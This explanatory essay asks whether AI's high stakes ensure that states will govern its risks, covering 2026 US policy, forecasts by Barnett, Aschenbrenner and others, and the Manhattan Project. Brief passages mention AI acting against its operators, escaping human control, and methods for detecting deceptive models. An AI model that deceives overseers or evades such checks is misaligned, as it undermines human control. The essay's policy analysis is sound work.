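# Whether AI's high stakes guarantee that states will govern its risks

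## What does it mean to say that governing AI risk depends on the state?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do large-scale harm by helping people break into computer networks or make biological weapons, or by acting against the wishes of those who run it. *AI risk governance* means everything anyone does to keep advanced AI from causing such harm: writing rules, testing systems, guarding them against theft, withholding them from release, responding to incidents, and making agreements. Governments do only some of this work. The political scientist Allan Dafoe writes in *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter on the field, that governance "consists of much more than acts of governments". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* places businesses on the front line and leaves governments to set basic requirements and organize the response when major risks arise.

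A *state* is a government together with its agencies, courts and armed forces. It can compel the people and firms in its territory, which no company can do. "US states" means California, New York and the rest, whose laws also count as state action. Many people reason that because AI is among the most important things happening today by almost any standard of value, governments are bound to step in and handle much of its risk. This inference is the *stakes argument*, and whether it holds depends a good deal on what "important", "step in" and "handle" mean.

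### Important by most values

Calling AI important by most values means that people who want very different things all have reason to care how it turns out. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives many of those reasons. On national security, he compares a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. On wealth, he expects very fast growth and possibly lasting job loss. On health, he expects new drugs to arrive faster than regulators can process them, when a typical candidate already takes seven or eight years. On liberty, he warns of surveillance of every citizen and armed drones that obey unlawful orders. He also warns that AI that escapes human control could, in extreme cases, threaten human survival.

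Amodei sells the technology he describes, so he has some interest in its seeming momentous. Dafoe's chapter is older and more academic, and its claim is just as large: AI could transform welfare, wealth and power more than the nuclear or the industrial revolution did. (The two are not quite independent witnesses, since Amodei thanks Dafoe for comments on his essay.)

Events in the United States in 2026 suggest that many people outside the industry now consider AI important. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a September poll reported in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". More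 than half of voters in an NBC exit poll for the November midterm elections said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Candidates had campaigned on lost jobs, rising electricity bills and the safety of children who talk to chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). People with different values can therefore all consider AI important, and exit poll voters who were angry about their electricity bills may not have been worried about catastrophe.

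Some people dispute the size of the stakes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has criticized talk of human extinction as extreme, according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. The lawyer Jonathan Tam treats the likelihood and timing of the worst outcomes as uncertain in *United States*, an overview of the new rules for developers. Trump has called AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet" but has also repeatedly called warnings about it a "hoax", as the Hindustan Times reports in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. So a head of government can believe that AI matters enormously without believing that it is dangerous. This complicates the stakes argument, because AI's importance gives a state a reason to do something about it but doesn't determine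 what the state will do.

### The forms of state involvement

*State involvement* is any state action that shapes how people build or use advanced AI, whatever its aim. Its main forms can be ranked by degree, from least to most involved. The examples here are American because the leading developers of *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are American companies.

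The most basic thing a state can do is gather information. In December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, amid concern that advanced chips might have reached China. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas on AI much more widely.

In his June order, Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Taking part is voluntary, the testing standards are confidential, and nobody has to publish the results.

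A state can also influence AI companies by buying from them. OpenAI has a contract to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems, and a large customer can ask for changes that smaller ones cannot. A state also has ways of showing displeasure that most customers lack. Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms of its own defense contract, and the administration has since fought in federal court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Both examples come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank sharply critical of the administration.

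Binding rules with penalties involve the state more than voluntary arrangements do, because a company cannot decline them. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and developers that fail to do so risk a civil penalty.

Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it can release a model. Whether the United States already has licensing is disputed. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which stayed shut down for nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Two weeks after the controls were imposed, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name.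 A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves private companies' releases (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026), and Trump's order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. OpenAI's explanation suggests that the arrangement is not wholly voluntary, but a company that grants a request is still in a different legal position from one that needs a license. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, that would remove the ambiguity by making approval compulsory.

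Ownership is the highest degree of state involvement. The American government bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but stakes in AI developers have so far only been discussed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has floated the idea that leading AI companies give the government 5% of their equity, as Moon (2026) relays in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Michael, asked whether the government should own such stakes, said "I hope not". Full state ownership or control is *nationalization*, and people call growing state control without ownership "soft nationalization". A state could also build frontier AI itself or with allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists only three possible builders of the most advanced systems: large technology companies, national governments, and a partnership of allies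 led by the United States.

The ladder is rough, since a higher rung does not necessarily bring more control, let alone more safety. The Intel purchase cost $8.9 billion and came without a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, whereas the Commerce Department took two models off the market without owning a share of Anthropic. Not every rung serves to reduce risk, either. When Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to coordinate federal policy, his stated purpose was to keep America in the lead. The force is a form of state involvement, but it counts as AI risk governance only to the extent that it also makes harm less likely.

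### Three claims that people run together

"Governments will have to step in" can be a prediction, a recommendation or a statement about what the problem requires, and people switch between these meanings without noticing. The claims to distinguish are that states will act, that if they act they will reduce the risk, and that the risk cannot be reduced without them. The second claim is conditional because it would otherwise include the prediction that states will act.

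An invented case shows that each claim can be true while the other two are false. A company trains a model that can break into bank computers and intends to tightly restrict access to it.

- The government steps in and demands a copy for its spies, who let thieves steal it. The state acted. Its action raised the risk, and the company would have contained the model perfectly well by itself.
- The government stays out. An official test would have found a hole in the company's security, so state action would have helped. But the company hired private auditors, and they found the same hole.
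- A rival has a similar model, and each company would hold back only if it could be sure of the other. Nothing short of a law can bind them both. The legislature passes no law, and the only bill that it was ever likely to pass would have made both companies hurry. Here the risk cannot be reduced without the state, and yet the state neither acts nor would have helped by doing what it was inclined to do.

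In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States found nothing in the text that legally compels the signers to change what they do or alters their commercial reasons for pressing on. The state had acted, but it was unclear whether the risk was any lower. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the companies endorsed measures including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and board reviews, all of which a company could adopt without government involvement.

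The case for needing states looks stronger when it rests on competition. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agreement among the leading laboratories does not bind them. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) relays the view that controlling the competition among American companies requires an agreement between the United States and China. Someone who accepts this view can still expect the two governments to agree on nothing, or on something useless. Amodei similarly wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but worries that its early steps are at least a year behind the technology.

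### The state-dependent share

AI risk governance can depend on states to different degrees. The *state-dependent share* is the fraction of that governance that would not happen if states did nothing directed at AI. In this scenario, courts still enforce contracts and police still arrest burglars, because without them there would be no AI companies to govern anything and the share would be 100% by definition. But there is no threat of AI regulation, so if a company behaves well only to avoid regulation, its good behavior counts as state-dependent even if legislators have done nothing.

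The share of governance that depends on states differs from the share that states now carry out. Suppose, for illustration, that reducing the risk takes ten jobs of equal weight. States now do two of them, companies and auditors do seven, and nobody does the tenth, which is a treaty. If states withdrew, companies would take over one of the states' two jobs, but three of the seven private jobs would stop, because only a law or the fear of one keeps them going. Five of the ten jobs therefore depend on states: the one that nobody else would take over, the three private jobs that would stop, and the missing treaty.

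In 2026, the share of governance that the state carries out has differed in both directions from the share that depends on the state. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which organizations could use their most powerful models, through programs named Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July, CNBC's sources said that the administration had begun to dictate the choice. If so, the state now carries out more of the governance, but the share that depends on it has hardly grown, at least to the extent that the companies would have kept choosing carefully. The limited release of GPT-5.6 is the opposite case. OpenAI limited the release, so it would count as private governance if we looked only at who acted, but Altman said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch until the government asked for something else. De Mooy thinks that the laboratories probably comply in such cases because resisting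 would be worse for them.

It is harder to say whether auditing depends on the state. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favors leaving most audits of AI companies to private firms, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep experts and partly because it would be unwise to give one institution so much power over AI. But it also holds that audits could decay into "compliance theater" without government oversight. On that view, most of the value of auditing depends on the state even though the state does almost none of it. So when *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including what to build and when to release it, it describes who decides now and leaves open how much of governing AI risk depends on the state.

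### What would make an answer robust

A conclusion about the share is *robust* if it still holds when we assume the stakes are as large as claimed. The conclusion that companies can manage nearly all of the risk by themselves is not robust if it rests on the premise that AI is just a better kind of office software, because that premise is false on Amodei's picture. A conclusion that rests on the shortage of experts in government is more robust, because higher stakes don't by themselves make experts easier to find. But it still needs checking, since a government that took the stakes seriously might attract more of them by paying more.

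The test matters because the need for states may grow with the stakes. Amodei thinks today's models should be regulated roughly as airliners are, with compulsory testing and a government that can ground unsafe ones. He adds that later systems may become more like weaponizable nuclear material and require harsher measures. An estimate of the state-dependent share that fits airliner-like systems may be much too low for systems that resemble nuclear material, and a robust estimate has to hold for both.

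## How does the argument from high stakes to state involvement run?

People who expect states to take charge of AI risk seldom write out their reasoning in full. Assembled from its main versions, the stakes argument has five premises:

1. AI will strongly affect things that most people and institutions value.
2. The people who run states will see this.
3. They will see it in time to prevent serious harm.
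4. They will have the means to act: legal powers, money, competent staff, and enough agreement with rival states.
5. They will aim at the risk, and not only at AI's other effects.

If all five hold, states will try to govern AI risk. Whether they would succeed is a separate matter.

High stakes are good evidence that leaders will notice AI, since a technology that changes wages, weapons and medicine all at once is hard to miss, but not that they will notice in time. AI that can do AI research could improve faster just as it becomes more important, so higher stakes might even mean less warning. High stakes make governments better able to act, because they become readier to spend money and stretch old laws, but they also make developers richer and rival states less willing to hold back. A government could also consider AI vital and want more of it, without wanting to govern its risks.

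The doubts add up. Anyone who gives each of the last four premises an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, should give all four together only about 41%. (The chance that states reduce the risk could still be higher than that, because a state may reduce it by accident while pursuing something else.)

### Noticing the danger

In November 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote an essay against what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In many stories about AI catastrophe, society notices the danger too late or does little about it. In one story he cited, AI causes billions of dollars of damage, which is out of the news within days. Barnett thought events had already refuted this assumption. Within about a year there had been a US executive order on AI safety (which President Trump has since revoked), an international summit in Britain, a congressional hearing,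 an open letter in support of a pause, and a statement by leading AI scientists about the risk of extinction. All of this happened while AI had done little harm and had barely affected the economy, so he expected the reaction to grow along with the technology.

Barnett gave three reasons. First, people think ahead and often, though not always, rely on well-informed experts. Second, AI will improve continuously and noticeably over years, so people will have time to study the failures of weaker models first. Third, people naturally want AI not to kill everyone. He estimated a 60 to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States will adopt rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model inside a realistic simulation, question it after altering its internal settings, or have a second model check its answers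 for lies. He did not claim that these methods would catch every deceptive model.

Most of this concerns whether people will notice in time. Only the point about not wanting to die concerns what a government would aim for, and that point is about people in general. The forecast is also more modest than it sounds, because it could come true even if the rules passed in 2034 and covered very little. Barnett accepted that governments might act aggressively on AI and still hardly change the chance of extinction if they designed the rules badly.

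Stefan Schubert, whom Barnett quoted with approval, had made a more general version of the argument years earlier in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He noted that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, an error he called "sleepwalk bias". For example, Marx thought that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, and others predicted that the world would run short of resources or that computers would fail on January 1, 2000. Schubert gave two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. People also mix up predictions and warnings, so that "there will be a disaster" often means "there will be a disaster unless somebody does something". Because somebody usually does act, the prediction turns out too gloomy.

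Readers answered with disasters that people had failed to prevent, such as the First World War and the financial crisis of 2008. One pointed out that settling the question would require a representative sample of past warnings, which is hard to assemble. Schubert replied that he had never claimed that people always act, and that sleepwalk bias is one reason to be less pessimistic, which other reasons could outweigh. His examples also concern people in general rather than states in particular. Companies as well as governments, for instance, repaired their software before the year 2000. Schubert could therefore be right that someone will deal with AI risk even if states do not.

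He went on to list the conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- People cannot clearly see that it is coming.
- They can see it, but it is not vivid enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns.
- Conflicts get in the way, or each party waits for the others to bear the cost.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

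AI fares better on some of these than on others. American voters already care about it. But the United States and China each have reason to fear that restraint would benefit the other, and nobody yet knows how hard it will be to control systems smarter than people. Schubert himself suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, might be a danger that people cannot see clearly in advance.

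Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, claimed in 2017 that there is no fire alarm for AGI. A fire alarm is useful even when people already smell smoke, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected no event to do the same for AI. He argued that leading scientists would believe AGI was close only when they could see how to build it with the tools they had, their own work no longer felt difficult, and AI impressed them in ways that still seemed magical. By then it would be too late for an orderly response.

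Barnett replied that this belonged to an older picture of how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had described "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team finds some deep insights and builds a program that, within weeks or hours, improves itself until it overpowers everyone. If AI arrived like that, society would have nothing to react to beforehand. Instead, companies have released a series of steadily better systems to the public.

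Barnett is clearly right about visibility, but the point about common knowledge is less settled. Most Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI, while their president has called the warnings a hoax. Many people suspect danger, but there is no warning that all of them accept.

### Noticing in time

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, adding that he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry" but saw no alternative here.

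In Aschenbrenner's account, AI first becomes too impressive to dismiss, earning large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beginning to automate software engineering. A frightening demonstration or discovery follows, perhaps that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading laboratories. Scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that AGI is near. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington turns somber and people in the Pentagon start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The laboratories "voluntarily" merge, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner did not think this required literal nationalization. The laboratories might relate to the Defense Department roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin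 do.

Aschenbrenner's main analogy is Covid. In late February 2020, hardly anyone in authority seemed to take the virus seriously, and the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to see Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He takes this as evidence that a government can seem inattentive and then take extraordinary action once a threat is close enough.

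The analogy is good evidence that governments have the means to act, but it offers little evidence that they act in time. The shutdown came after the virus had spread, and Aschenbrenner calls the response late, crude and blunt. A late response to an epidemic still saves many lives, because each avoided infection prevents others, but a late response to AI may achieve much less. If thieves have already copied a model's files, guarding the building will not undo the theft. Aschenbrenner sees this problem, since he considers a government project inevitable but leaves open when it will begin and whether it will be competent.

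Some people in government took up the idea quickly. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation of how the United States could set up and guard such a project, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream.

The project itself has been slower to appear. *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), a review of his predictions two years on, finds that eight of his concrete forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true by May 2026 and that eight others had failed. The failures include the merger of the laboratories, the trillions from Congress, the coalition of democracies and tighter export controls. It is a little early to call these failures, since Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028.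 So far, though, his predictions about technology and infrastructure have been much more accurate than his predictions about how governments would respond.

Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund, and on November 24, 2026 he sent its investors a letter of more than 160 pages. In it he predicts "full-on superintelligence", meaning AI far smarter than any human, in 2028, as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. According to NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa*, he qualifies this with "barring a regulatory ban" and adds that serious regulation would probably be good for investments in AI. He also estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under heavy restrictions, according to the Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*.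 Anthropic is one of his fund's largest bets, so he is not a neutral judge of whether regulation would hurt it.

In these passages, bans and restrictions are possible but not certain. That is compatible with the 2024 chapter, because a government could run an AGI project without banning anything. But the project he called inevitable is very different from the regulation Barnett expected, so a reader who cites both men as evidence that "the government will step in" is combining two separate forecasts.

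### Security officials and their means

Seth Herd (2025), in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, gave a reason to expect governments to act before most politicians understand AI. He argued that elected officials may be slow to see what AGI could do, but people who work on national security are more analytical and farsighted, and they deal with the balance of power between countries every day. They will probably notice first and alert the politicians.

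Herd also thought that states would need few new powers. He dismissed nationalization as too clumsy, especially if AGI is close. In the milder approach he described, a couple of government representatives visit each leading lab, say that their bosses would like to follow its progress, and add that everybody would prefer to keep things unofficial. They may also mention legal consequences. American law already restricts the export of technology with military uses, and Herd thought it was broad enough that a lab would be foolish to reply "see you in court." He called himself "not remotely expert in government or law" and took some of his legal analysis from chatbots, so a lawyer might well disagree with it.

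Later events have fit this part of his forecast. He named both the legal tool and the informal style more than a year before the export controls on Anthropic's models and the request OpenAI reported about GPT-5.6.

It is harder to tell whether security officials moved first. In December 2026 the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter on AI. The government and eight technology companies urged everyone to move quickly to new forms of encryption. But the previous week's issue, *AI #196*, had already reported senators' calls for action on AI, and the president had signed his order on AI in June, so the politicians do not seem to have been far behind. The agencies' advice was also about protecting secrets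 from attack, which is much easier than controlling the most powerful AI systems.

Herd is more skeptical than Barnett about governments' motives. He thinks governments are unlikely to address extinction risk out of moral duty, but will want AGI for the power it brings and will want to keep others from having it. This could reduce the risk even if that isn't their aim, because fewer AGI projects would mean fewer chances for one to go wrong or for someone to misuse the result. Governments could also start a more hostile race with one another. Herd leaves open whether government control would be good on balance, and whether it would come soon enough to keep the number of projects small.

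### From caring about AI to acting on its risk

People can all believe AI is the most important issue of the decade and still want different things from government. A health minister who wants new drugs sooner has a reason to speed AI up, while a union leader whose members fear for their jobs has a reason to slow it down. A general who worries about falling behind China wants more powerful models and fewer people who know how they work. A parent may have no opinion about the pace of AI and just want chatbots to stop flirting with teenagers. A government that listened to all four might adopt almost any policy on AI.

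The step from caring about AI to acting on its risk is therefore the weakest in the stakes argument. A legislature could be split evenly among members who want to speed AI up, members who want to slow it down, and members who want to protect children from chatbots. Even if every member ranked AI as the top issue, the law that passed would probably be the one about children, because neither of the other groups would object to it. That law might be excellent, but it would do little to keep people from losing control of a powerful model. Strong public interest can even lead a government to look for the smallest measure that will satisfy both voters and the industry.

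Barnett could answer that nearly everyone shares one value, staying alive. This is the best support for the premise that states will direct their efforts at the risk, and it grows stronger as the danger becomes more obvious. But staying alive is a reason to slow down only if people think the danger comes from the AI itself, and it is a reason to hurry if they think the danger comes from a hostile country with better AI. Aschenbrenner partly shares both views. He wants the government to build AGI fast enough to beat China, then use some of its lead to make the technology safe. It is unclear how much of its lead a frightened government would agree to give up.

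Even states that agree about the danger may be unable to act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik wrote in 2014 that he found it hard to imagine society ignoring advanced AI forever, and he expected heavy debate about AI policy in the coming decades. But he thought AI might turn out like nuclear weapons, which everyone fears but countries cannot stop because they are in an arms race. In that case leaders would see the danger in time and sincerely want to reduce it, but the argument would still fail because rival states had not reached an agreement.

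### Relying on someone else to act

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has offered a version of the stakes argument. He thinks the underlying risk of AI wiping out humanity is fairly high, but that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to him in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They find it insane that the head of a company would race to build something so dangerous in the hope that others will deal with the danger.

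People in the AI industry regularly tell Yudkowsky and Soares that regulation will fix the problem. In Washington, they often meet policymakers who think the companies have their AI under control. An adviser they know described Congress in June 2025 as mostly not believing the companies' statements that they were working on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that almost everyone in power expects somebody else to solve the problem.

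These are anecdotes from two people with a strong view, and Washington has paid more attention to AI since. But they show a gap in Pichai's reasoning. People rally in response to risks that they perceive and think are theirs to deal with. If engineers and politicians each expect the other to handle the risk, it can rise a long way without anyone rallying.

The same gap makes the stakes argument partly self-defeating. A state cannot respond well to AI unless people have drafted laws, designed tests and trained inspectors beforehand. If those people hear that the state is bound to respond, some of them will reasonably work on something else, and the response will come later or be worse. Schubert saw this danger in his own argument. He wrote that predictions of disaster can prevent disasters by alarming people, and that optimistic predictions may defeat themselves in the same way. *Predictions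 about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes how forecasters in this position change an outcome by predicting it.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of responding well to AI if everyone who could help it prepare does so, a 40% chance if nobody does, and a chance that rises linearly in between. Suppose also that the share of people who don't prepare equals the published forecast. A forecast of 90% then leaves only 10% of them preparing, and the true chance falls to 45%. A forecast of 40% leaves 60% preparing, which raises the true chance to 70%. Only a forecast of 60% turns out accurate.

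Real people respond to forecasts less mechanically than this, and most never read any. The effect matters if the people who read forecasts about AI policy are the ones who would do the preparing, as many of Barnett's readers might be. Tomasik, for example, thought that early work on AI policy had some value but not an astronomical amount, partly because "society will pick up the slack" once the topic became prominent. It is sensible for one person to believe this, but if everyone who might do the work believes it, the work won't get done. A forecaster can avoid much of this problem by saying that the state will probably act if a certain amount of preparation happens and probably won't otherwise.

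### Working on the quality of regulation

Barnett urged effective altruists, who try to use their time and money where it does the most good, to work on making AI regulation thoughtful and well targeted, because he thought regulation would come whether or not they pushed for it. He worried more about hasty rules than about missing ones, and preferred cautious advice from experts to broad public campaigns. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act as a warning. Congress passed it in 1998 with support from both parties. It banned people from breaking digital locks even when they copied nothing illegally, and some critics believe it made computers less secure by discouraging research on cryptography. Barnett also wanted people to look for problems that regulators would probably neglect, such as long-term drift in the values of future AI systems.

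Whether Barnett is right to advise working on the quality of regulation depends heavily on how likely regulation is. Suppose the rules a government would pass if left to itself would remove 20% of the risk. If those rules have a 90% chance of passing, making them certain to pass would remove only another 2% of the risk, while making them twice as effective would remove another 18%, so his advice would be right. If they have a 30% chance, making them certain to pass would remove another 14% and making them twice as effective only another 6%, so his advice would be wrong.

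It also assumes that one can improve a law without helping to bring it about. Sometimes this is true, as when an expert corrects the technical definitions in a bill that will pass anyway. But strict rules cost companies money, and companies can lobby to weaken them. The public pressure that gets a law passed may also keep its strict parts in. If so, people who leave campaigning to others will have less chance to improve the law.

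Finally, Barnett's advice assumes that regulation will come soon enough. He expected rules against deceptive AI before 2035, and Aschenbrenner now expects superintelligence in 2028. If both are right, the rules could arrive six years after the systems they were meant for.

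## When did states take control of a dangerous technology?

Aschenbrenner imagines officials asking for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The original Manhattan Project is the most famous case of a state taking charge of a dangerous technology. The American government built the atomic bomb in secret and then kept nuclear work as a government monopoly. It also took over the country's radio stations in 1917 and began to license pilots and aircraft under a 1926 law. Because the state acted in all three cases, we can't use them to estimate how often states act, but we can see how long it took and what officials were responding to.

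### From fission to the Manhattan Project

In the early 1930s, leading physicists doubted that anyone would soon use the energy inside atoms. Ernest Rutherford, the first person to turn one element into another artificially, called such hopes "moonshine" in 1933. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that firing neutrons at uranium broke its atoms into two roughly equal pieces. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that each split released an enormous amount of energy. Frisch named the process *fission*.

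A splitting atom also gives off neutrons, which might split more atoms and start a chain reaction. That reaction could produce heat and power if controlled, or be a bomb if not. Niels Bohr brought the news to a physics conference in Washington on January 26, 1939, and American physicists quickly grasped its importance, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the Department of Energy's history of the program.

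Some physicists tried to contain the danger themselves. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including a study of Szilard by Katja Grace. Grace concluded that he had limited or ambiguous success at best, though his efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Szilard could only ask for secrecy, but in June 1940 Vannevar Bush, the new head of a federal research committee, blocked further articles on uranium, eighteen months after scientists in Berlin had discovered fission.

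Szilard also turned to the government. With his help, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt on August 2, 1939, that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that he believed Germany was supporting the research. The outbreak of war in Europe delayed the letter, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. The economist Alexander Sachs, a friend of the president, delivered it on October 11. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. Roosevelt told an aide, "This requires action!", according to the Nuclear Museum.

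The government's action was small. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under the director of the National Bureau of Standards. On November 1, 1939, it recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, and in February 1940 the government made its first payment, of $6,000. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940, and university scientists did the work.

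This caution was more reasonable than it looks now. Enrico Fermi, who was trying to produce a chain reaction at Columbia University, thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs. The promising form, uranium-235, is chemically identical to it, so chemical methods could not separate the two. A machine of the kind available in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. No one knew whether pure uranium-235 would explode or merely blow itself apart with little damage. Officials could accept that an atomic bomb would matter enormously and still doubt that anyone could make one during the war.

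In 1941 Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the research. Its first committee reported in May that a bomb might come at some unknown date, but certainly not before 1945. In July a second committee, which paid more attention to engineering, could not promise any immediate applications. Neither report gave Bush a practical case for spending much more.

A few days later he received a draft from Britain, where the government had set up a group codenamed the MAUD Committee in the spring of 1940. Its scientists estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. They also chose a method for separating the uranium. Bush now had a specific plan from scientists whom he and the president trusted, and Gosling credits it with helping the American effort "turn the corner".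 (It was also too optimistic, because the bomb took four years.)

On October 9, 1941, Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production. In November a third academy committee broadly confirmed the British conclusions and put the cost of separating enough uranium at $50 million to $100 million. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7. On January 19, 1942, Roosevelt returned the committee's report with a handwritten "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe. Funding then grew very quickly.

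| Date | Federal money for the project |
|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000, the first payment |
| December 1941 | $400,000 for one line of research at Berkeley |
| Mid-1942 | $54 million for the Army's share of the proposed 1943 budget, and about $30 million for research |
| December 1942 | $500 million, with presidential approval for full-scale plants |
| End of the war | About $2.2 billion spent |

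The US Army took over construction for the atomic bomb program in the summer of 1942, and the program became known as the Manhattan Project. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people and was comparable in size to the American automobile industry. Many of these workers learned that they had been helping to build an atomic bomb when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

Roosevelt gave the atomic bomb project his final approval on December 28, 1942, four years after the discovery of fission and almost three and a half years after Einstein signed his letter. Historians could choose other start or end dates. Gosling argues that no single decision created the project and that the essential pieces were already in place in January 1942. Even by that measure, a serious commitment came three years after Bohr's announcement.

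### What closed the gap

Between 1939 and 1942, evidence grew that someone could build an atomic bomb soon, and the United States entered the war. The bomb's possible consequences did not grow much in that time. Einstein's letter, which the Nuclear Museum considers vital, got the president's attention, but that led only to a committee and $6,000. The large sums came after the British estimate and Pearl Harbor.

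The British findings and the Japanese attack came only five months apart, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Bush had taken the findings to Roosevelt and sent him the third academy report before the attack, so the project was already speeding up in peacetime. But Roosevelt had authorized only research by then, and it is doubtful that he would have spent half a billion dollars on three unproven processes if the country had stayed out of the war.

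Demonstration played a smaller part in the state's move into nuclear technology than one might expect. On December 1, 1942, General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, told the DuPont company to start designing and building a plutonium plant. Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago the next day. The government was paying for a factory before anyone had shown that the underlying reaction would work, because its officials thought they were behind Germany and could not wait for proof.

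Szilard feared that Germany was vigorously pursuing a bomb, but German research never got beyond the laboratory and had foundered by the middle of 1942. American intelligence learned this only in 1944. Had Szilard been right, the three years the United States spent on small committees might have let Germany finish first. The Manhattan Project shows that a state can act on an enormous scale after a slow start, but it succeeded in time partly because Germany made even slower progress.

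Other governments had access to much of the same physics, but none built a bomb during the war. Fission was discovered in Germany, but the country never settled on a coherent strategy. Britain had the best plan in 1941 but could not spare the resources while fighting for survival. Japan's program lost priority as materials ran short, and Germany occupied France in June 1940. If high stakes had been enough to produce a large program, all of these countries would have had one.

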